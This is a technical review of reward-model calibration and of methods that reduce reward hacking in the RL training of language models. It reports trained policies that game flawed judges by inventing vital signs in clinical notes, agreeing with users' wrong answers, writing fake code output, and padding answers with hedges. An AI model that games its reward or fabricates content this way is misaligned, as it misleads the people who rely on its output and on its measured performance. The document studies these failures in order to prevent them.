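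The best policy was trained with a reward that added SWE-RM's score to a fixed bonus for passing the unit tests. It solved 54.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, 3 points more than a policy trained on the unit-test reward alone. That result supports adding a graded score to a pass-or-fail reward, but it is not direct evidence about calibration.

More training data improved both the reward model's calibration and its discrimination between solved and unsolved attempts. With 500 labelled attempts, its ECE was 0.481, about seven times that of a model trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000, selection sometimes got worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single bad attempt with a very high score can be chosen over better ones.

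### Reasons to doubt that calibration caused the collapse

The training algorithm standardises rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and ran without a KL penalty. Therefore, when the score is the whole reward, shifting or rescaling all of B's scores by a constant would not have affected training. B's reliability diagram shows both over- and underconfidence, so some of its calibration error would remain after standardisation, but ECE does not measure how much.

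Shum and colleagues also measured the calibration of A and B on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, but started their training runs from a smaller Qwen3 model. They computed AUROC over attempts pooled from 500 tasks, so a reward model can get a high value partly by scoring attempts at easy tasks higher. This does not help in training, which compares only attempts at the same task.

A policy can also collapse for reasons that no rescaling would fix. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on arithmetic with an exact checker that they had deliberately corrupted. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy added the word and kept most of its reasoning, but its performance levelled off below its potential. When the accepted word was "python" instead, the policy learned to write code-like text followed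 by an invented result, and its true reward fell almost to zero. Random errors at moderate rates only slowed training.

No order-preserving correction would have changed those runs, because the checker gave only two rewards and the algorithm standardised them. Egashira and colleagues also found that training could collapse even when the initial false-acceptance rate was very low, and that one error pattern caused collapse while another with a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau. B may have overrated some easily learned kind of failed attempt in the same way, which its average calibration and AUROC would not reveal.

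A good average ranking also does not guarantee a good policy. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of language-model judges, and measured how well each judge agreed with stronger reference models. On the hard medical tasks, two judges had almost the same agreement score (an F1 of about 0.76, where 1 is perfect), but training with Gemma 4 26B produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B left the policy worse than before. Agreement was still informative, since very weak judges tended to do harm, but it did not correctly rank the judges by the quality of the policies they produced.

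Shum and colleagues built two reward models that come close to allowing a fair test of calibration. The models differed only in whether their training data included a third task collection. Both had an AUROC of 0.807, but their ECEs were 0.138 and 0.067. On attempts by a stronger agent, the AUROCs were 0.765 and 0.766 and the ECEs 0.107 and 0.033. The paper doesn't report training a policy on each model, which would have shown far more about calibration than the comparison of A and B.

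### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues vary which outputs are labelled for recalibration. In their protocol, experts label a small number of outputs, the labels are used to correct the judge, and the policy is then trained on the corrected judge. Researchers usually draw the outputs from the starting policy. The paper proposes envelope sampling, which draws them from a distribution that favours outputs that training might make common.

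The argument starts from regret, the shortfall in true reward, net of the KL penalty, compared with a policy trained on the true reward itself. If h is the true reward, r the corrected judge and ρ the distribution from which the labelled outputs come, then

regret ≤ C · Var_ρ(h − r) / (2β)

The recalibration error, Var_ρ(h − r), is the variance of the error that remains after correction, measured on outputs from ρ. C is the coverage factor described earlier, measured here against ρ. The proof moves the reward gradually from r to h. Regret is a weighted average of the error's variance under the intermediate policies, divided by 2β, and C converts each of these variances into the variance under ρ. A constant error adds no regret, which is consistent with the earlier algebra on shifts.

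The rare exploit from the previous section shows how the two factors trade off. With the raw score and labels from the starting policy, C is 60 and the variance is 0.04, so the bound is about 5.9, against an actual regret of 1.0. If half the sample consisted of exploits, C would fall to 2, but the variance would rise to 1 and the bound would still be 5. The better sample barely improves the bound by itself, but it makes the judge's error visible, and correcting that error lowers the bound.

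To choose ρ, Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every reward that differs from the judge by no more than a set amount. For each output, they take the highest probability it could reach after training on any of these rewards, and they normalise the results to sum to one. The resulting envelope distribution has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any distribution, by a 1987 theorem of Shtarkov's from coding theory.

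The envelope needs only one number per output: p, its probability under a policy already trained on the uncorrected judge. Before normalisation, the output's weight is

p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−σ/β)), where σ = min(M/√(p(1 − p)), S)

M limits the typical size of the judge's error, and S limits the error's range. The method assumes that the true reward lies within these limits, but the researchers concede that a developer usually cannot verify this.

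To sample from the envelope, a developer trains a trial policy on the raw judge, draws outputs from it, and randomly accepts or rejects each one, favoring outputs that the trial policy rarely produces. Recalibrating before training therefore requires an extra training run, which the developer then discards. Rejection sampling also becomes impractical when S/β is large. In one simulation with only five possible outputs, it would have needed about 240,000 draws per accepted sample. The alternative is to train a policy with a bonus for rare outputs. This worked in small settings where the researchers could list every output, but they have not yet shown that it works at scale for language models.

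They also prove how many labels are necessary in a simplified case. Suppose the judge overrates K bad outputs, which together make up a fraction ε of what the starting policy produces, and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. Finding all K is then a coupon collector's problem, like completing a set of cards from random packets. Envelope sampling needs on the order of K log K labels, and no other distribution can do substantially better. Ordinary sampling needs about 1/ε times as many.

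### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

In the larger experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness on nine elements, including vital signs. The judge gave credit for blood pressure and heart rate readings even when the transcript contained none. A reference model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for expert physicians, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's scoring rubric after seeing eight labelled notes.

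The results after 128 training updates, pooled over three seeds and 192 notes per trained policy, were:

| Policy | Completeness (original judge) | Quality (reference model) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.830 | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Rubric rewritten from ordinary samples | 0.875 | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Rubric rewritten from envelope samples | 0.852 | 0.658 | 1.0% |

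The rubric based on ordinary samples led to reward hacking, with notes that looked more complete but were worse. Basing the rubric on envelope samples prevented this, but the resulting notes were not noticeably better than the untrained model's, so the benefit was mostly avoiding harm. The two trained policies were equally good after 32 updates and differed in quality only later.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Of the 38 notes with heavy fabrication in the ordinary-sample group, 26 came from a single seed, and the 95 per cent interval for the group's 19.8 per cent rate runs from 4.7 to 42.2. Dandapanthula and colleagues kept one pair of rewritten rubrics and repeated the training with two new optimiser seeds, stopping at 64 updates. Heavy fabrication appeared in 15 of 128 notes with ordinary samples and 10 of 128 with envelope samples, compared with 13 of 64 and none of 64 under the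 original optimiser seed. An earlier version of the experiment, which used older models and one seed, did find the same pattern in 1,600 notes per policy, with heavy fabrication in 17.4 per cent of notes with ordinary samples, 0.2 per cent with envelope samples and 22.1 per cent with no recalibration.

The weighting may also be unnecessary. When the notes for labelling were drawn directly from the trial policy, without the accept-or-reject step, 1 note in 192 was heavily fabricated after 64 updates, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for ordinary samples. The two better methods had 17 of their 24 labelled notes in common. The weighting did help in simulations where the judge overrated several bad outputs by very different amounts, because the trial policy concentrated on the most overrated output and rarely produced the others.

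The experiment has a more basic limitation as evidence on calibration, because rewriting a rubric changes what the judge checks. One note in the study listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other readings, although the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal. The original judge gave it 18 out of 18, a score that an accurate and complete note could also receive. Recalibration would map both notes to the same new score, but an instruction to check the readings against the transcript can separate them. The rewritten rubrics therefore improved the judge's discrimination, in addition to any effect they had on its calibration.

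The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also did not use the scale of the scores. DPO raises the probability of the better output in a pair relative to the worse one. For each conversation, the researchers ranked notes from the starting policy by score, then paired the best with the worst and the second best with the second worst. A strictly increasing correction to the original judge's scores would have produced the same pairs, and so the same policy, unless it shrank the score gap in some pair below the cut-off of 0.01.

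The reference is itself a language model. This matters more for the quality scores than for the count of invented readings, which is a fairly mechanical check against the transcript, though no physician confirmed the scores or the count.

### A judge that rewards agreement

In the other, simpler experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only between that answer and the correct one. The judge was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. Dandapanthula and colleagues read the starting probabilities from the model and calculated the optimal policy from the formula for π*, with β at 0.25, rather than training a network.

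The starting policy was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time, and optimising for the raw judge raised this to 37.7 per cent. The researchers then replaced the judge's score with the true reward on labelled answers. With 256 labelled answers drawn from the starting policy, the error rate was still above 33 per cent, because 97 per cent of those answers were correct. With 256 labelled answers drawn from the envelope, it was 2.1 per cent. Labelling all 116 answers to the 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the starting policy.

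This experiment isolates the effect of the labels' source better than the clinical one does, because everything else is exact. But the case is artificial, since the sycophancy was written into the judge's instructions. The test also used the same 58 questions that supplied the labels, and a label on one question did not affect the score for any other, so the results don't show whether the correction generalises.

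### A correction by score would have needed fewer labels

Item-by-item correction requires unusually many labels for a recalibration method. In the simplified case behind the label-complexity theorem, the judge gives all K bad outputs the same score. A correction that assigns a new value to each score would repair all of them as soon as the sample contained one. Finding one takes about 1/ε draws from the starting policy on average, however large K is. The lower bound of K log K therefore applies to correcting outputs one at a time, not to Platt scaling, binning or isotonic regression.

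The same reasoning applies to the trivia task if the judge reliably scores agreement above correction. Isotonic regression would flatten the reward, as it did for the rare exploit, and leave the policy at its original error of 3.1 per cent. If the sample contained no wrong answers, the fit would only need to hold its last value beyond the labelled range. A few ordinary labels would have prevented almost all the harm that remained when 256 labels were used to correct only their own items.

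Reducing the error below 3.1 per cent would require histogram binning and at least one labelled wrong answer. A sample of 100 ordinary outputs would include at least one wrong answer about 96 per cent of the time. If the judge's scores for right and wrong answers fell into separate bins, the error could then drop to about 0.06 per cent, the same as with the true reward. But with only a few wrong answers in the sample, the result would depend heavily on the placement of the bin edges.

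These results are calculated, and nobody appears to have run the comparison. They suggest that the form of the correction can matter as much as the source of the labels. In the clinical task, a correction based on the score would probably achieve less, because honest and fabricated notes both receive the top scores. It could at most stop training from pushing the model toward those scores.

Developers may also have reason to skip the envelope weighting for score-based corrections. Optimisation preserves the mix of outputs within each score level, so samples from a fully trained trial policy give the right average for each level, with many more labels at the top levels. Envelope sampling favours the rarer outputs within a level, so a developer would have to reweight the labels to restore the original mix.

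### An experiment that adjusts strategy weights

*Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, 2026) reports that calibration reduces the spread of a judge's biases. In the experiment, an agent keeps a set of weights over 11 prompting strategies. Each round, it tries one strategy against a fixed alternative, a language model judges which response is better, and the agent adjusts that strategy's weight. Liu compares this with a version in which the judge states a probability and the size of the adjustment depends on it. The result is not direct evidence about training with calibrated reward models, because the experiment trains no model and measures no true reward.

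The outcome measure is a coupling coefficient, which shows how far the weights learned on visual tasks depend on whether the agent had previously adapted to text tasks, or the reverse. The probability version lowered it by 20 per cent in one direction and 49 per cent in the other, meaning that less of the earlier adaptation carried over. The coefficient does not measure the quality of the agent's answers, and the calibration step used no labels of true quality.

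The two versions also use different update rules. The standard rule multiplies a winning strategy's weight by 1.08, which adds about 0.007 to a starting weight of 1/11. The probability version can add as much as 0.08 to the weight, and adds 0.016 even when the judge is only 60 per cent confident. Larger steps could erase earlier adaptation faster and so lower the coefficient even if calibration had no effect. In a control that made the standard rule's steps for wins and losses equal, the larger of the two reductions shrank from 49 to 21 per cent.

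The paper names DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM5.2 as its models in some places and DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o in others, and it gives its main effect as both 20 to 49 per cent and 23 to 31 per cent. Because of these inconsistencies, it is best not to treat the paper as evidence for or against recalibrating a reward model before training.

### A run that would isolate calibration

A clean test would use one reward model and change only the scale of its scores. The researcher would fit a single strictly increasing correction to labelled outputs of the starting policy, then train one set of policies on the raw scores and another on the corrected ones, with the same prompts and seeds. AUROC would be identical for both sets of scores because the correction preserves their order. Existing comparisons lack this control. Even in Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison, where the runs differed only in the reward,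 the better calibrated judge also ranked answers better within groups.

For the reasons given earlier, these runs need an algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and scores with more than two levels. The researcher should also tune β separately for each reward or compare the policies at equal KL divergence. A third set of runs, using raw scores linearly rescaled to match the mean and spread of the corrected ones, would test whether the shape of the correction has any effect beyond that of the rescaling.

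Recalibrating a reward model may also affect how fast the policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy, which depends only on how it ranks outputs, from its reward variance, which depends on how far apart it scores the outputs the policy is likely to produce. The size of the training gradient is tied to this variance, so policies trained with two reward models that rank outputs identically can learn at different rates. A correction that pulls overconfident scores together could therefore make training both slower and safer, and the two effects might be hard to tell apart in a comparison after a fixed number of steps.

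Some existing methods change the scale of the rewards but keep their order. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) spreads out the rewards within each group while preserving their mean and ranking. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with its rank among the starting policy's outputs for the same prompt, scaled to between 0 and 1, and calls this calibration. Neither method uses labels of true reward for its adjustment, so a score of 0.8 after the *InfAlign* step means that an output scored higher than 80 per cent of the starting policy's outputs, and it could still be a wrong answer. The isolating run could use their training code almost unchanged, with a correction fitted to labels replacing the existing adjustment.

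## Correcting known biases in reward scores before training

Developers who know that a reward model overvalues a feature, such as length or a confident tone, can correct for it without collecting new quality labels. Such corrections reduced reward hacking in published training runs. Most of them change which output scores higher, so these results support removing particular ranking errors but are only weak evidence for adjusting the scale of the scores. The one correction below that changes only the scale delayed hacking but did not raise the policy's best performance.

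### Length

Reward models tend to score long answers higher, and policies trained on them learn to write at greater length. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of an unbiased reward and a bonus that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|)

where |y| is the number of characters in the answer. They assume that true quality does not, on average, depend on length. Any trend in the average score as answers get longer is then bias, and subtracting the trend leaves the unbiased part:

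corrected reward = r(x, y) − r̂(|y|)

Here r̂(|y|) is the average score that the reward model gives to answers of about length |y|, estimated by locally weighted regression. For each answer, the algorithm fits a straight line of score against length to a fixed fraction of the scored answers, those closest in length, with the most weight on the nearest. It then refits the lines with less weight on answers whose scores lie far from them. This takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on a single processor, and about 150 pairs of answers are enough for nearly the full benefit.

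The first test used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Across 33 reward models, the regression alone raised the benchmark score by a mean of 2.93 points, deducting 0.001 from the reward per character raised it by 2.18, and making that deduction before running the regression raised it by 3.11. Some of this gain comes from the benchmark itself, because always picking the shorter answer scores 60 per cent. The regression's gain was largest, at 3.14 points, when the researchers subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias, an overcorrection that makes a reward model favour short answers.

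Training a policy on the scores is a better test of the correction. The researchers sampled five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, scored them, and trained the policy by DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answer to each prompt. The length correction can change these pairs because it reverses the ranking of some answers that differ in length. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each answer with a baseline model's and a statistical adjustment removes the effect of length.

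| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Raw scores | Flat deduction | Length regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 47.0 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

The regression beat raw scores by 7 to 10 points, but a crude deduction per character achieved more than half of that gain in three of the four cases. The adjusted win rate also rests on the method's assumption that length is not quality. Eight ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following provide a separate check. Training on raw scores lowered the average result on them by 1.8 to 8.4 points, and the regression recovered 36 to 67 per cent of that loss.

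The correction can do harm when longer answers are actually better. Suppose long answers to some prompts deserve 1.5 points more than short ones, and the reward model gives them 2 points more. The regression subtracts all 2 points, which replaces an error of 0.5 with an error of 1.5 in the other direction. Huang, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and multiply the subtracted term by an adjustable constant. The right constant in this example is 0.25, but one cannot work that out from the scores alone. They trained with values from 0 to 1, and the adjusted win rate was highest at 1 in all four cases, though that measure is poorly suited to detecting a real benefit of length.

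With a small labelled sample, the developer could use a more principled method, which is to estimate the average score and the average true reward at each length and subtract only the difference. This would calibrate the reward model within groups of similar length. Subtracting each prompt's mean score before fitting the regression should also help. Otherwise, if prompts that call for long answers happen to have high baseline scores, this will show up as a length bias in the pooled regression.

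### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that reward models also give higher scores to answers that express certainty. They appended a confidence score to answers from RewardBench, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, scored the high-confidence copy of the same bad answer higher 87 per cent of the time. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher in 59 per cent of pairs, compared with 8 per cent when neither had a confidence score.

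They propose two remedies. PPO-M acts before reinforcement learning and fine-tunes the reward model on copies of its preference data with confidence scores added. The loss is

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

so the reward model learns to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. This needs no new labels, but it does retrain the reward model, which recalibration usually avoids. Afterwards, the reward model for their Llama policy preferred low confidence on 62 per cent of rejected answers, up from 6 per cent. Its accuracy on answers without confidence scores hardly changed.

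PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement from the answer, obtains a score r for what remains, and computes

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

where m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence therefore works like a stake. At full confidence, the reward's distance from the running average doubles, while at zero confidence the reward equals the running average however good the answer is.

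The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B when it reasons before answering. ECE here is the gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy, so it does not directly measure the reward model's calibration.

| Training | GSM8K: ECE / accuracy | CommonsenseQA: ECE / accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.257 / 73.9% | 0.177 / 73.6% | 0.473 / 41.1% |
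| PPO with confidence prompts, original reward model | 0.255 / 74.3% | 0.265 / 71.9% | 0.554 / 40.8% |
| PPO-M | 0.191 / 77.0% | 0.156 / 73.5% | 0.428 / 43.7% |
| PPO-C | 0.155 / 76.4% | 0.117 / 71.9% | 0.329 / 46.8% |

The second and third rows are the most informative comparison because only the reward model differs between them. Asking for confidence while using the biased reward model made overconfidence worse on two of the three tests, and correcting the reward model before training reversed this. This is good evidence that a known bias in the reward causes a matching fault in the policy. Scores for general conversation stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

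PPO-M and PPO-C improve calibration mostly by lowering the policy's stated confidence overall. If a policy is overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, that gives almost 100 per cent for ordinary PPO, 96 per cent for PPO-M and 92 per cent for PPO-C, though all three were less than 78 per cent accurate. The AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.52 with ordinary PPO to 0.55 with PPO-M and 0.56 with PPO-C, so confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC fell slightly.

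PPO-C's formula also gives no incentive to state a moderate confidence. The reward is linear in s, so a policy does best by stating 10 out of 10 when its expected score is above average and 0 when it is below. A reward based on the Brier score would avoid this, because a policy minimises its expected squared error by stating its true probability of being right. But that reward would need correctness labels, which PPO-C was designed to do without.

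Length and stated confidence are easy to measure, but other biases are harder to isolate. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that length bias, overconfidence and sycophancy persist in five high-quality reward models. They reduced the biases towards length, certainty and answer position with linear probes, which find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the unwanted feature. Sycophancy and a preference for particular models' styles were harder to reduce this way.

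### False precision

A reward model can also go wrong by scoring equally good answers differently. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One leading reward model scores Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won titles there that year. It scores Jack Sock, who did not win one, at −18.8, slightly above Farah.

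They define specificity as the probability that two equally good answers receive the same score, within some tolerance:

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε | a and b are equally good)

A reward model can rank good answers above bad ones perfectly and still have low specificity, meaning that it gives different scores to equally good answers. This happens if quality comes in whole steps and the reward equals quality plus an error smaller than half a step. A better answer then always scores higher, but two equally good answers almost never tie. When the error depends on a feature the policy can learn, such as tone, the policy can raise its score by changing only the tone.

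Reward clustering merges scores that the reward model cannot reliably tell apart. It uses Monte Carlo dropout, running the reward model four times on each answer while randomly switching off 2 per cent of its internal units. The spread of the resulting scores estimates the model's uncertainty. Treating each score as normally distributed, the algorithm computes the probability that two answers' scores differ by less than a chosen margin. It groups answers into clusters in which this probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.8, for every pair, then replaces each score with its cluster's rank (1, 2, 3 and so on). The researchers chose the margin and the threshold using 13 handwritten prompts. Clustering lengthened training by about 15 per cent.

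Under GRPO, merging scores into clusters can remove meaningless differences that rescaling can't. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but four score 5.0 and four score 5.1. GRPO's standardisation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, as if half were right and half wrong, whatever the scale of the scores. Putting all eight in one cluster makes every advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing from the difference.

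Clustering can also erase real differences. On a set of prompts with several correct answers, it raised the specificity of the GRM reward model from 41 to 79 per cent, but the share of good-bad pairs that the model ordered correctly by a clear margin fell from 97 to 83 per cent. Clustering also misses errors that the reward model makes consistently. In the Wimbledon example, Djokovic and Farah would stay in separate clusters because their scores are 18 points apart and the margin used for that reward model is 10 points. Isotonic regression uses quality labels to decide which scores to merge, whereas clustering uses how much the reward model's output varies.

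To test the effect on hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on two kinds of preference pairs. In most pairs, the better answer followed the instructions correctly. In the other 10 or 20 per cent, the two answers were equally correct and differed only in whether they used hedging words such as "possibly". With the 20 per cent mixture and raw scores, the policy got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. Clustering limited the hedging and preserved performance on the main task. Clipping extreme scores worked well with the 10 per cent mixture but failed badly with the 20 per cent one.

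They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, using three seeds for each setting. Clustering beat raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons across tests of instruction following (IFEval), school math (GSM8K) and competition math (MATH), and they count the other 14 as unchanged. On MATH, the large gains came where raw scores had damaged the policy. With ArmoRM, average accuracy rose from 19 to 38 per cent under the weaker KL penalty and from 21 to 45 under the stronger one, both still below the starting policy's 47. With a better reward model, Skywork V1, the gains were only 1.6 and 0.7 points. One of the 14 comparisons was a fall from 52 to 33 per cent, which counted as unchanged because a single collapsed run made the standard deviation very large. With three seeds per setting, the tally of 10 improvements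 and no declines probably understates the risk of clustering.

### Extreme scores

Another approach reduces the incentive to chase very high scores, without identifying what makes them wrong. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score with

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of an answer that the starting policy gave to the same prompt. With several reference answers, they average the results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the predicted probability that people would prefer the new answer to the starting policy's. Subtracting r_ref also cancels each prompt's arbitrary zero point.

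For any one prompt, the transformation keeps the order of the answers and changes only the gaps between their scores. Raising a score from 0 to 1 above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 6 to 7 adds less than 0.002. A policy whose answers already score well above the reference therefore gains almost nothing by exploiting the reward model further.

The experiments used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a model with two billion parameters. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting policy, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

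| Reward | After one pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% |

When trained on raw scores, the policy ended up writing nonsense. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced phrases such as "enchanting architectural mosaics". The sigmoid prevented this collapse, even after a second pass through the data, when the minimum-maximum method failed. It did not improve the best checkpoint, so its benefit is that developers have more time to stop training before the policy deteriorates. Clipping probably failed because its ceiling was tied to the running mean and rose with the scores.

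Part of the benefit may come from the change of scale. The sigmoid limits the gain over a response as good as the reference to less than 0.5, so the same KL penalty is relatively stronger. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also improved the win rate. The minimum-maximum method, which only shifts and rescales the scores at any given moment, did almost as well over the first pass.

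The sigmoid does not make the scores accurate either. Fu and colleagues compared the predicted preference with the judge's win rate and found reasonable agreement up to about 0.8. Above that, where hacking happens, the win rate fell as the predicted preference rose. Because the reward stays between 0 and 1, an exploit's probability can again grow by a factor of at most e^(1/β), but with their KL coefficient β of 0.005 that limit is e²⁰⁰, which is too large to offer practical protection. The flat top of the sigmoid slows the policy's progress towards an exploit, but the researchers accept that hacking would appear if training went on long enough.

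They attribute some of the stability to the value head, whose prediction errors grew when rewards were large and stayed small with the sigmoid. Under GRPO, which has no value head, they saw no reward hacking even with raw scores. This suggests that the value head matters, but GRPO also standardises the rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the value head's role.

### A bounded bonus when the checker is exact but incomplete

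Reward hacking can also occur when a program checks the output exactly but covers only part of what the user wants. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies requests with added constraints, such as including exactly five numbers in the answer. A model can satisfy the checker with "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and ignore the question. The paper's correction, CALIF, applies to a programmed reward rather than a learned one.

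CALIF measures how natural an answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. It uses ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the starting policy assigns to the answer given the request alone. Before training, the starting policy answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them, and the ℓ values of these two answers become a lower and an upper bound. During training, the reward depends on where a new answer falls:

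- Below the lower bound, it is the fraction of constraints satisfied.
- Between the bounds, a bonus of 0.1 is added if the answer satisfies at least one constraint.
- Above the upper bound, it is zero.

The upper bound is needed because very predictable text is often repetitive. When the researchers simply added a bonus for higher likelihood, answers from their smallest model grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and filled up with repeated phrases. Judged quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 on a ten-point scale. This happened even though the bonus could never exceed 0.1, so limiting the size of a reward helps little when it favours the wrong behaviour. GRPO can worsen the problem. When every answer in a group passes the checker, only the bonus differs between them, and standardisation scales those small differences up to the size of a full reward.

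On average across five model configurations, training on the checker alone raised constraint satisfaction from 27 to 45 per cent but lowered answer quality from 4.5 to 3.0. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction only to 35 per cent, but answer quality was 4.6. On three other benchmarks with broader criteria, CALIF beat the starting policy on 40 of 45 measures, compared with 14 for the checker alone.

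Yoon and colleagues also tested whether tuning the KL penalty could replace their correction, CALIF, a comparison that most of this literature lacks. For the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.0 per cent, barely above the starting 22.2. CALIF reached 28.8 per cent at about the same quality, so a stronger KL penalty cannot explain CALIF's benefit. CALIF uses no labels of true quality, so it is calibrated only in the sense that it takes its bounds from the starting policy's behaviour.

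### Which corrections change the ranking

The corrections differ in whether they can put one answer to a prompt above another that used to outscore it.

| Correction | When it acts | Order of answers to one prompt | Measured effect on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length regression | Before DPO | Changes with length | Shorter answers, smaller losses on benchmarks |
| PPO-M | Before PPO | Changes with stated confidence | Less overconfidence |
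| PPO-C | During PPO | Changes with stated confidence | Less overconfidence |
| Reward clustering | During GRPO | Turns close scores into ties | Less hedging, fewer damaged policies |
| Centred sigmoid | During PPO, with references from the starting policy | Stays the same | Later collapse, same best performance |
| CALIF | During GRPO, with bounds set beforehand | Changes with likelihood | Quality stays near its starting level |

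The centred sigmoid comes closest to isolating the effect of scale, because it keeps the reward model and the ranking fixed. But its shape comes from the Bradley-Terry formula rather than from labels, and the KL penalty was not tuned separately for each reward in the main comparison. The results show that changing the gaps between scores can postpone hacking, but not whether gaps fitted to true reward would do better.

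The other corrections work by using information that isn't in the score, such as an answer's length or the reward model's uncertainty about the answer. Calibrating the score alone would miss most of these gains. None of the six methods estimates how much true reward a given score corresponds to, so their results support correcting a reward model's known faults before training, but they don't show that training a policy requires a calibrated score.

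## Starting language-model training with a wrong value head

A badly initialised value head can make training collapse even when an exact checker supplies the reward. The cause is a bias towards stopping early, which results from how PPO computes advantages and matters most for long answers. In several published runs, training the value head alone for a few dozen steps before updating the policy prevented the collapse. There is much less evidence that a wrong value head causes reward hacking.

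### How a value error enters the advantage

With the discount factor at 1, generalised advantage estimation computes the advantage at step t from the one-step surprises δ:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the value head predicts the correct expected return plus an error e, which depends on the text so far. Each surprise then contains an extra eₜ₊₁ − eₜ. Every later error enters the sum twice, first with a plus sign and then, one step later, with a minus sign and a slightly smaller weight. Collecting the terms gives

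error in Âₜ = −eₜ + (1 − λ)(eₜ₊₁ + λeₜ₊₂ + λ²eₜ₊₃ + …)

The sum stops at the end of the answer, where nothing remains to predict and the error is zero.

The first term, −eₜ, is the same for every possible next token, so it only adds noise that averages out, although PPO's clipping can keep it from averaging out when the algorithm reuses a batch for several updates. The rest of the expression depends on which continuation the chosen token leads to. If the value head underrates some continuations, the update makes the tokens leading to them less likely. This bias disappears only when λ is 1 or when the later errors happen to cancel.

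Suppose the value error in a 1,000-token answer rises steadily from −0.5 at the first token to 0 at the end, and λ is 0.95. The weights on later errors add up to almost exactly 1, and their average distance ahead is 1/(1 − λ) = 20 tokens. Near the start of the answer, the later errors therefore contribute about −0.49. If the policy ends the answer there instead, they contribute nothing. The update therefore penalises continuing by about 0.49 relative to stopping, so answers get shorter.

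That penalty is large compared with the rewards from a typical checker, which might give 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Stopping without a solution earns −1, while continuing has an expected reward of 2p − 1, where p is the chance of getting the answer right. The true advantage of continuing is therefore 2p. The value error outweighs this advantage when p is below about 25 per cent, so the policy would learn to stop without a solution on hard problems.

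The table shows the same example at other settings of λ.

| λ | Penalty for continuing, early in the answer | Share of the final reward that reaches the first token directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.49 | Practically none |
| 0.98 | 0.48 | Practically none |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.004% |
| 0.9993 | 0.14 | 51% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

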